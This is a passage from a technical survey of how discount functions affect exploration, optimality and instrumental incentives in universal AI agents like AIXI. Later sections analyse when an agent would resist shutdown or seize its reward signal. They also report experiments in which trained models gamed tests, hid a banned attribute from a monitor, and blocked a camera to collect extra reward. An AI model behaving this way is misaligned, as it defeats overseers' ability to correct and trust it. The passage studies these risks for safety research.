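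The simplest case is a bandit, a problem named after slot machines. Each action pulls one arm, and the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. Suppose the first arm always gives a reward of 0.9. The second arm's reward is also constant, but the agent knows only that it is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The agent can find out which by pulling the arm once.

If the agent tries the second arm, it expects a reward of 0.2 at the present step instead of 0.9, a loss of 0.7. If the arm yields 1, the agent gains 0.1 at every later step, so the expected gain is 0.02 per later step. Trying the arm is therefore worthwhile only if all later steps together weigh more than 35 times as much as the present one.

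With geometric discounting, all later steps together weigh $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times as much as the current step, which is 19 times for $\gamma=0.95$ and 99 times for $\gamma=0.99$. The agent with $\gamma=0.99$ tries the second arm immediately, while the agent with $\gamma=0.95$ stays with the first. The first arm's rewards don't change its beliefs about the second, so it faces the same decision at every step and never tries the second arm. With probability 0.2, it therefore loses 0.1 per step for ever. Staying is still optimal under its own discounting, because staying has a normalised value of 0.9 and trying has $0.2+0.8\times0.95\times0.9=0.884$. A higher $\gamma$ lowers the probability of a payoff of 1 needed to justify trying the second arm, but for any $\gamma$ below 1, the agent never tries it if that probability is small enough.

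An agent with the quadratic weights $1/(k(k+1))$ does try. At step $k$, its later steps together weigh $k$ times as much as the present one, so from step 36 on, trying is better than never trying. But the agent waits until about step 70, because its weights fall steeply at first and it gains by putting off the loss from trying.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* has a case in which the agent even knows that a better arm exists. One arm pays $1-\varepsilon$. Of $n$ others, one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the good one. With three or more such arms, a geometric agent that maximises expected value never looks for it if

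$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.95$ the bound is about 0.048. An agent that earns 0.96 from the safe arm therefore keeps pulling that arm, even though it is certain that one of the others pays 1.

### When no mistake is permanent

A growing horizon fixes this kind of failure in a large class of environments. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) studies ergodic Markov decision processes, which Hutter defines as those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The agent can reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent.

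His agent plans with a mixture of a finite or countable class of such processes, in the way AIXI plans with $\xi$. He proved that if the discount weights have a finite sum and

$$\frac{\gamma_{k+1}}{\gamma_k}\to1,$$

then the agent's normalised value converges with probability 1 to the value of an agent that knew the true process from the start. Hutter calls such an agent self-optimizing. The condition makes the effective horizon grow without limit. Quadratic weights meet it, since their ratio is $k/(k+2)$, and geometric weights don't, since theirs is always $\gamma$.

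The proof has two parts. In the first, Hutter constructs a cruder agent that succeeds. At step $k$, it acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from what it sees, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. With a growing horizon, the random phase can keep getting longer while its share of the remaining weight shrinks to zero. For a quadratic agent at step 10,000, a random phase of 100 steps takes up 1% of the remaining weight. With $\gamma=0.95$, the same phase takes up 99.4% at any age, which leaves 0.6% for the steps where the agent uses its estimates.

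He then shows that the agent that plans with the mixture does well whenever some other agent does. It has the highest value on average over its beliefs, so its average shortfall is no larger than the cruder agent's. If it gives the true process weight $w$, its shortfall in that process is at most $1/w$ times its average shortfall. With probability 1, $w$ stays above some positive number, so the shortfall goes to zero along with the cruder agent's.

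Hutter has a similar result for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Exploring for about $m^{2/3}$ steps brings the average reward to within a constant times $m^{-1/3}$ of the best. For a lifetime of a million steps, that means about 10,000 steps of exploration, or 1%.

### Optimal in the limit

AIXI has to reckon with every computable environment, including those with traps and those that change after a million steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for this setting. Let $V_t^*$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's actual history at step $t$, and $V_t$ the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

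$$V_t^*-V_t\to0 .$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(V_t^*-V_t\right)\to0 .$$

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms that pay 0 and 1, and pulls the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With $\gamma=0.95$, its value is at least 0.05 too low at each of these steps, so it is not strongly optimal. But it makes only ten such pulls in its first thousand steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero.

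Both standards compare the agent's performance only with the best that is still achievable. An agent that walks into an inescapable trap at step 1 counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. He showed that AIXI, like any agent that plans with a mixture whose starting weights are fixed, eventually stops exploring in some environments. This failure therefore doesn't depend on a contrived programming language, unlike the one caused by the indifference prior.

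An example shows how exploration ends. An agent can press up, which gives a reward of 1/2, or down, which gives nothing, but it thinks that a long enough run of downs might make every further down give a reward of 1. Suppose such a run takes up a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight. Staying with up is worth 1/2, while the run is worth 3/4 if it works and 3/8 if it fails. Considered on its own, the run is therefore worthwhile only if the agent assigns a probability above 1/3 to its working.

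If the run fails, the agent rules out environments that had at least a third of the weight, so the weight of every remaining environment grows by a factor of at least 1.5. Because no weight can exceed 1, an agent that gives the true environment a starting weight of 1/1,000 can make at most 17 failed runs before it gives up for good. The agent can never distinguish this environment from one in which runs start to work only after it has given up.

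The title of Orseau's later article, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), most naturally refers to agents for which a program can calculate, at each step, how far ahead they look. This includes geometric, power and near-harmonic discounting, but not Hutter's universal discount, whose horizon outgrows every computable function. Lattimore and Hutter's version of the argument needs this restriction because their misleading environment must detect when a run has been long enough for the agent's horizon, and the environment is computable only if that length is.

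Orseau adds in his abstract that AIXI's behaviour is "still the most rational one". The two-armed bandit supports this, since trying the second arm would have lowered the agent's expected value. An agent can maximise expected value at every step and still fail to become optimal in its actual environment.

### Which discounts allow optimality on average

Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result from AIXI to every deterministic policy. For any computable discount, no such policy is strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments. In an environment where up gives a reward of 1/2 and nothing else is ever rewarded, a strongly optimal agent must stop making long runs of downs at some step $T$, because its value would drop by at least 1/8 at the start of each run. A second environment is identical except that long runs of downs are rewarded after step $T$. The agent never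 makes such a run, so it behaves as before and its value is at most 1/2. Pressing down from any later step onward would have a value of at least 3/4, so the agent always remains at least 1/4 below the optimal value.

They suspect that strongly optimal policies do exist for some incomputable discounts, but expect these discounts to be pathological.

Weak optimality allows an agent to explore forever if it does so less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal with geometric discounting. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At each step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log n$ steps. By step one million, it has started about 14 bursts of at most 14 steps each, so it has spent fewer than 200 steps exploring.

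These bursts are enough because the horizon is constant, so every burst is eventually longer than it. If an error in the agent's model keeps lowering the value the agent obtains, each burst has some fixed chance of following the sequence of actions that exposes the error. With infinitely many bursts, at least one does so with probability 1.

With quadratic weights, by contrast, no policy in their setting is even weakly optimal. The horizon now equals the agent's age, so finding a hidden reward may require choosing down at every step from $t$ to $2t$. Suppose up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. During the first half of such a run, the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the best. By step $2t$, these steps make up a quarter of its life, so each run lowers its lifetime average value by at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many such runs. After its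 last run, it can't detect whether a later one would raise the reward for down to 1. In a world where it would, the agent's value stays at least 1/8 below the best forever.

The burden of exploration depends on how long a necessary test is compared with the agent's age. In an ergodic process with finitely many states, the agent can learn what it needs in stretches that don't get longer as it ages, so exploration takes up a smaller fraction of a growing horizon. The class of all computable environments, however, always includes some in which the test is as long as the horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, every such test uses up a fixed share of the agent's life.

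Lattimore and Hutter proved the negative result only for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, but believed it would hold for any computable discount whose horizon grows at least in proportion to age. They expected their construction to work for horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. A later agent, BayesExp, alternates between maximising reward and maximising how much it expects to learn. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, it is weakly optimal, even in random environments, if the horizon grows more slowly than age, which includes most of the cases between logarithmic and proportional growth.

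### Thompson sampling

The Thompson sampling agent in that paper acts on one randomly drawn environment per effective horizon. In the bandit with one good arm among many, it gives up the safe reward of 0.96 and tries the other arms until it finds the one that gives 1. It loses reward only early on.

The paper proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero for any fixed-date discount with a finite sum, including quadratic weights. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter, because convergence of the expected shortfall is a different standard from weak optimality. For example, an agent could, on reaching step $2^i$, explore until step $2^{i+1}$ with probability $1/i$. The chance that it is exploring at a given time shrinks to zero, and so does its expected shortfall. But the probabilities $1/i$ have an infinite sum, so with independent draws the agent keeps returning to exploration,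 and its lifetime average gets worse each time.

For the undiscounted total reward, the horizon matters after all. Regret here is the best expected total over the first $m$ steps minus the agent's own. The paper proves that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than $m$ if the environment is recoverable and the discount meets three conditions:

- Every step has a positive weight, since the agent may otherwise waste the steps that don't count.
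- The weights never rise.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. With a horizon proportional to age, the agent might spend a fixed share of it exploring, infinitely often, and so lose a fixed share of its total reward.

Geometric weights meet all three conditions, but their horizon is constant, so even a finite environment where the agent can always return to the good states may not count as recoverable. The paper therefore suggests subgeometric weights, whose horizon grows with the square root of the agent's age.

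### Strong optimality through chance

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* also shows that the Thompson sampling agent is not strongly optimal. Suppose the agent earns 1/2 per step at home, and a two-step detour might lead somewhere better from some unknown time on. A failed attempt never rules out a later time, so the agent keeps trying forever. Halfway along the detour, it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the policy it sampled. With $\gamma=0.95$, its value at that point is about 0.024 below optimal, and this gap never shrinks.

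The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), avoids such commitments. It usually takes the action with the highest expected value, but for every length $m$ it also works out which $m$-step expedition it expects to learn most from. At each step it takes the next action of such an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. It completes an $m$-step expedition only if it randomly chooses the expedition's next action at each of the $m$ steps.

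This is how Inq avoids the 2011 impossibility result, which covers only deterministic policies. In the two-button example with $\gamma=0.95$, the next six steps carry just over a quarter of the weight. Suppose an agent presses down with probability $t^{-1/6}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step one million and 1% at step $10^{12}$. It presses down six times in a row with probability about $1/t$, and since these probabilities have an infinite sum, it keeps making such runs forever. Its value still approaches the best possible, because even in the middle of a run it will probably press up next. If a deterministic agent starts a run that it will finish, its value is already lower at the first step, because the remaining presses are certain.

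The trick depends on the length of the run. With quadratic weights, the agent would need $t/3$ downs in a row, and if its probability of continuing were small, it would almost certainly never complete another run.

Cohen and colleagues prove Inq's strong optimality only for bounded horizons. A horizon is bounded if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $m$ such that, at any age, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight lies more than $m$ steps ahead. Geometric discounting has a bounded horizon, although its weights never reach zero. The proof shows that Inq's predictions about the next $m$ steps become accurate for any fixed $m$. If $m$ grows with the agent's age, the errors need not vanish, because the horizon may grow faster than the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all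 computable environments, but they have no proof.

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids, where the agent had to find a tile that gives a reward three times out of four. All agents used $\gamma=0.99$ and planned six steps ahead. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 by 20 grid, it again matched BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because of the short planning window. When the Thompson agent draws an environment whose rewarding tile is more than six steps away, it finds no reward within that window and wanders at random, whereas the other two still head for unvisited tiles.

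### A guarantee without a model

AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, acts on predictions of its own reward over the next $H$ steps, but takes a random action with constant probability $\tau$. Because it never stops exploring, it can't become exactly optimal. The paper proves that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the parameters can be set so that the agent's shortfall from optimal eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour.

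The exploration rate $\tau$ must be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, and at most the same share of the discount weight may lie beyond the $H$ steps. Both limits shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a longer effective horizon requires a lower exploration rate and a larger $H$.

| For a shortfall of at most 0.1 | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, at most | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
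| Steps per prediction, at least | 149 | 917 |

A more patient AIQI has to explore less often and wait longer to check each prediction. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the permitted exploration rate goes to zero and $H$ grows without limit, so no fixed exploration rate and $H$ would work for an agent whose horizon keeps growing. The paper extends its results from geometric discounts to those that decay faster, but not to those that decay more slowly.

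### How fast the horizon may grow

Hutter's theorem fails if the horizon stays constant, whereas the theorems about Inq and AIQI have been proved only for horizons that don't grow.

| Guarantee | Geometric | Subgeometric | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture agent becomes optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes | no | yes | yes |
| Weak optimality in general environments (BayesExp) | yes | yes | impossible for deterministic policies |
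| Expected shortfall goes to zero (Thompson sampling) | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret grows more slowly than time in recoverable environments (Thompson sampling) | yes, but few environments qualify | yes | not covered |
| Strong optimality in general environments (Inq) | yes | not covered | not covered |
| Shortfall stays below $\varepsilon$ (AIQI) | yes | not covered | not covered |

Geometric weights have the most guarantees, but they lack the one for ergodic processes. Only subgeometric weights have the first four without qualification. Their horizon grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age, so the agent has time both to recover from mistakes and to learn about the steps within its horizon. At step one million, the horizon is about 1,400 steps. Hutter favoured quadratic weights because their horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, which introduces no time scale, but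 this growth also makes them do worst in general environments.

These guarantees are of uncertain value to a discounting agent, which cares most about the near future, because they all concern the limit and most come without any rate of convergence. Asymptotic optimality also requires reckless exploration. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* points out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might hide a treasure, and that once it is caught, all its actions are equally good and it counts as optimal. An agent that always stays with the safe arm avoids the traps but is not asymptotically optimal.

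## Horizon length and instrumental incentives

An agent has an instrumental incentive to do something if the act helps it get more reward later, whether or not the act itself produces any. The usual examples are gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and taking control of the reward signal. These acts often reduce reward at first, so how strongly an agent pursues them depends on how it discounts future reward.

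### A threshold for long projects

Suppose an agent at step $k$ earns $r$ per step and can start a project that pays nothing for $n$ steps and 1 at every later step. The training course in the section on effective horizons was a project of this kind, and a plan to seize the reward signal would be another. As with the course, the agent gains if and only if the share of the remaining weight that falls after the first $n$ steps exceeds its present income:

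$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+n}}{\Gamma_k}>r .$$

For $r=1/2$, the project has to be shorter than the effective horizon: at most 13 steps for $\gamma=0.95$ and fewer than $k$ steps for a quadratic discounter. With a fixed lifetime, it has to take fewer than half of the remaining steps, so near the end no project is short enough.

For any income $r$ between 0 and 1, the quadratic agent gains if $n<k(1-r)/r$. This bound grows with $k$, so every finite project of this kind eventually becomes worthwhile if it stays available.

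How much reward an agent will give up now for more later depends as much on its present income as on its horizon. An agent with $\gamma=0.95$ that already earns 0.99 per step won't give up one step's reward to earn 1 per step permanently. A quadratic agent with the same income at step 1,000 will give up as many as 10 steps' reward.

### When the project may fail

Suppose the project succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure the agent goes back to earning $r$. The condition becomes

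$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+n}}{\Gamma_k}>\frac{r}{r+p(1-r)} ,$$

which for a quadratic agent means $n<k\,p(1-r)/r$. A low chance of success postpones the age at which the project becomes worthwhile, but doesn't rule it out. The table gives the longest worthwhile project, in steps.

| Agent | Income 0.5, certain success | Income 0.9, certain success | Income 0.5, 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | 13 | 2 | 1 |
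| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 68 | 10 | 9 |
| Quadratic, step 100 | 99 | 11 | 9 |
| Quadratic, step 10,000 | 9,999 | 1,111 | 999 |
| Fixed lifetime $m=1{,}000$, step 900 | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| Fixed lifetime $m=1{,}000$, step 990 | 5 | 1 | none |

If failure instead means no further reward, for instance because the operators switch the agent off, the project is worth $p\,\Gamma_{k+n}/\Gamma_k$. The ratio $\Gamma_{k+n}/\Gamma_k$ can't exceed 1, so the agent never tries the project if its chance of success $p$ is no higher than its income, whatever its discount function.

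A short horizon can also make an agent act sooner. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and can try to seize the reward signal. An immediate attempt has a 60% chance of success. Preparing first raises the chance to 90%, and the agent still receives 0.5 per step while it prepares. Failure again means no further reward. Preparing is better if more than a quarter of the discount weight falls after the preparation. The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ will therefore prepare for up to 27 steps, and a quadratic agent at step 10,000 for almost 30,000. If preparation takes 100 steps, the agent with $\gamma=0.95$ makes its attempt immediately, with only a 60% chance of success.

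Resisting shutdown requires much less patience than a long project does. An agent that is about to lose all future reward gains nothing by complying, so it will accept any finite number of unrewarded steps to stay on, even 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.95$. The operators could instead offer it a reward of 1 per step for a while if it accepts shutdown afterwards. If resisting would secure 0.5 per step forever, the agent with $\gamma=0.95$ accepts an offer of 14 steps, while an agent with quadratic discounting at step 10,000 requires more than 10,000 steps.

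### Control over the reward signal

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, write that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power in the world to intervene in the provision of its own reward. This conclusion requires several premises, though they say it follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximise reward.

The agent must care about the reward signal rather than the task the signal is meant to measure, as AIXI does by definition. It must also have some course of action that would give it lasting control over the signal. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that neutralises everyone who could take that control back. A later paper on the same design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), adds that no designer can close every loophole in how an agent gets its reward.

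The agent must then find out that such a course exists. It may fail to, because AIXI stops exploring in some environments and might never test the possibility. But it can also learn about its situation from ordinary observations, without any risky experiment.

The last premise is that the plan passes the threshold. If taking control takes a million unrewarded steps, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ that otherwise receives ordinary rewards will never attempt it, however well it understands the plan. An agent with quadratic weights eventually will, if the opportunity lasts and success is likely enough. Whether "eventually" is correct in the claim about AIXI therefore depends on the discount function, which AIXI's definition leaves open.

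A short horizon does not protect against a route that the agent can complete within it. Aslanides's agent took such a route in its maze with a horizon of only six steps.

### How AIXI regards its own death

As described earlier, the probabilities in $\xi$ may add up to less than 1 at each step. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies at that step. The paper proves that a value-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with reward 0 that it can never leave.

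The consequences depend on the range of the rewards. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, because death has value 0, which is then the best possible outcome. Shifting all rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but here it makes an agent that avoided death seek it.

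These two theorems hold for any of the usual discounts, but the discount matters when death takes effort. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.5 per step and can bring about its death by accepting −1 per step for $n$ steps. It does so only if more than half of the remaining discount weight falls after those steps, which is the same threshold as before.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, since an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

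AIXI is bad at learning how dangerous its environment is. Suppose it has a 1% chance of dying at each step. $\xi$ also contains a twin of this environment that is identical except that the agent never dies. Each step AIXI survives is evidence for the twin, and the only evidence against it would be AIXI's death, from which AIXI learns nothing. After 1,000 steps, the weight of the true environment relative to its twin has fallen by a factor of about 23,000. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero.

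Belief in a constant risk of termination shortens an agent's horizon only while the belief lasts. The risk acts like an additional geometric discount, so an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ that believes in a 1% risk per step behaves as if $\gamma$ were about 0.98. At an income of 0.5, it then accepts projects of up to 34 steps. As it survives and stops believing in the risk, this limit rises to 68 steps. Designers who want a short horizon therefore have to build it into the discount.

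AIXI doesn't conclude that it is immortal. If jumping off a cliff would kill it and it never jumps, nothing it observes weakens its belief that the jump is deadly.

### Power and the discount rate

The threshold applies to one project and one known stream of rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what holds for most reward functions. They study Markov decision processes with finitely many states, geometric discounting and an agent that knows the rules. They define the power of a state $s$ as

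$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right],$$

where $R$ is a random reward function and $V^*_R$ is the best achievable value under it. The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, over which the agent has no control. Power in this sense is the average reward that an agent could secure if it didn't yet know its goal.

In one of their examples, each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has power 1/2 for every $\gamma$, because the agent gets whatever reward that state happens to have. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. In a third case the agent can stay where it is or visit a second place, but must come straight back. Its power is

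$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

which is close to 2/3 for $\gamma$ near 0 and falls to 0.58 at $\gamma=1$. A short-sighted agent values being able to reach the second place next step, and hardly minds that it can't stay.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, one state has at least as much power as another for most reward functions if the first state's options include a copy of the second's. "Most" here means that, among all the ways to reassign the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the first state as the second. They prove a similar theorem about which action is optimal. These results require strict symmetries that few environments have.

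The other results assume $\gamma=1$, where only the long-run average reward matters. The agent then tends to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more places to settle. A shutdown state is a single place that the agent can't leave, so the best policy avoids it for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

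A small calculation shows what happens for values of $\gamma$ in between. Suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state, or walk through a corridor of $L$ rooms and then choose one of nine final states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The rooms give 0.5 on average and the best of nine final states gives 0.9. If $q$ is the share of the weight that falls after the corridor, shutdown is optimal with probability

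$$1-\left[0.5\,(1-q)+0.9\,q\right]=0.5-0.4\,q .$$

| Chance that shutdown is optimal | 1 room | 14 rooms | 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ($\gamma=0$) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | 12% | 30% | 50% |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Quadratic, step 100 | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Quadratic, step 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Options affect an agent's choice only if they lie within its horizon. The greedy agent compares only the shutdown state with the first room, so it has no tendency to seek or avoid shutdown. The quadratic agent becomes more averse to shutdown as it ages, even though its goals and environment stay the same.

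Turner and colleagues prove a more limited result for $\gamma$ near 1. Power changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more power at $\gamma=1$ also does so for $\gamma$ close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether that action is also optimal there. They conjecture that optimal policies for $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to many non-optimal decision procedures and reports results on transferring incentives from one discount rate to another.

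### Doubts about what the theorems predict

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems don't support the catastrophic conclusion people draw from them. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could keep its options open in order to help people. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that agents pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

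He then challenges the counting argument by applying it to a modified case. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within it but never leave. In the corridor example, a Dreamland of 100 states would contain the best place to settle in 100 out of 109 cases, so at $\gamma=1$ the agent would enter it 92% of the time. If this works, designers could easily remove the danger. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as one, counting states was never a good guide to whether it avoids shutdown.

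Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearrangements of them. Even if most rearrangements would favour some act, we can infer little about a particular agent unless its training could easily have produced those rearrangements. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed.

These are good objections to predicting the behaviour of trained systems by counting reward functions, but they are weaker against the argument about AIXI and its reward signal. AIXI's goal isn't drawn at random, and it has no second goal, such as fairness, that could restrain it. The threshold then determines whether the agent acts, given its beliefs about what it could achieve.

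Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He uses finite decision trees with a utility for each final outcome, and measures an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one choice makes available every distribution that another does, plus others, an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to take it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost surely takes that choice.

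Tarsney proves that when options open some possibilities and close others, as most real choices do, no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes a single outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, because its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9.

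Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can serve almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the theory is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and predicts little for agents in a world of many rivals where seeking power has large drawbacks. His model has no discounting, but for an agent that discounts, delay is one of those drawbacks. With $\gamma=0.95$, absolute power that arrives after 100 unrewarded steps has a normalised value of at most 0.006, so an agent that can earn a reward of 0.01 on every step would turn it down.

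### Episodes in a sealed room

Designers could also choose a short horizon. Cohen and colleagues propose BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that maximises only the reward of its current $m$-step episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends.

This agent is time inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because it ignores the rewards of the next episode until that episode begins. The inconsistency is useful here because, during any episode, the agent has no reason to gather power for a later one or to give up reward to control what it does then.

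Limiting the episode length would not be enough to stop an agent from taking over its reward. At the start of a 1,000-step episode, an agent that earns 0.5 per step would accept a project of up to 499 steps, and that project might include such a takeover. The room is meant to remove that option. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door has opened, and by then it has received all the reward it tries to maximize.

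BoMAI learns by occasionally letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of such an episode goes to zero. They also prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's, and they expect it to be far higher.

Cohen and colleagues' safety result is more conditional. BoMAI could come to believe a false model of the world that fits its observations but gives it a reason to influence events outside its box. To prevent this, they set its starting weights to penalise models that need a lot of memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this flaw needs more memory than the true one. If they are right, a severe enough penalty makes the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as desired. The evidence for the assumption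 is thin and comes from a public leaderboard for simulated tasks, where memory use among better-than-median programs rises with the size of the environment.

The proof covers only the long run, and no computer could run the algorithm. Within the episode, BoMAI still has an incentive to convince the operator that its answer is right, even if it is wrong. It might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving, and that a deceptive but unambitious agent leaves people free to find the error and try again.

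### Myopic optimisation with approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, shortens the horizon to one step. It trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its present action, which amounts to $\gamma=0$. This reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so that the agent can still carry out long tasks. The agent's foresight therefore comes from the overseer rather than from the rewards that actually follow.

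One can prove that a myopic agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an agent with an ordinary horizon has an incentive to control all of them. The myopic agent still has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

Three experiments compared the myopic method with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended partly on whether the program passed those tests. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but trivial tests. It scored higher than the myopic model on the measured reward but lower on a separate set of good tests.

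In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, that model's performance dropped sharply, while the myopic model's did not.

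The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can collect the reward twice. Without discounting, this increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The fully myopic agent never learned to block the camera, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to do so. But when the overseer's judgements were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

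A myopic agent can still pursue later outcomes if the approval signal depends on them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the hidden hints came back. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but its immediate reward now included the outcome of later steps.

With this method, the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough for those systems.

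A one-step horizon does not remove every incentive to cheat. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers, because that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch, provided that each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. If a single step is a month-long plan, an agent with a one-step horizon still plans a month ahead.

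In 2020, Ngo raised doubts about the value of myopic training. A system trained this way may still learn to pursue aims of its own over longer periods, because the training removes the reward for doing so without guaranteeing that the system won't. This objection doesn't apply to BoMAI, whose objective is part of its definition. A trained system, however, may plan over a different horizon from the one implied by the discount in its training objective.
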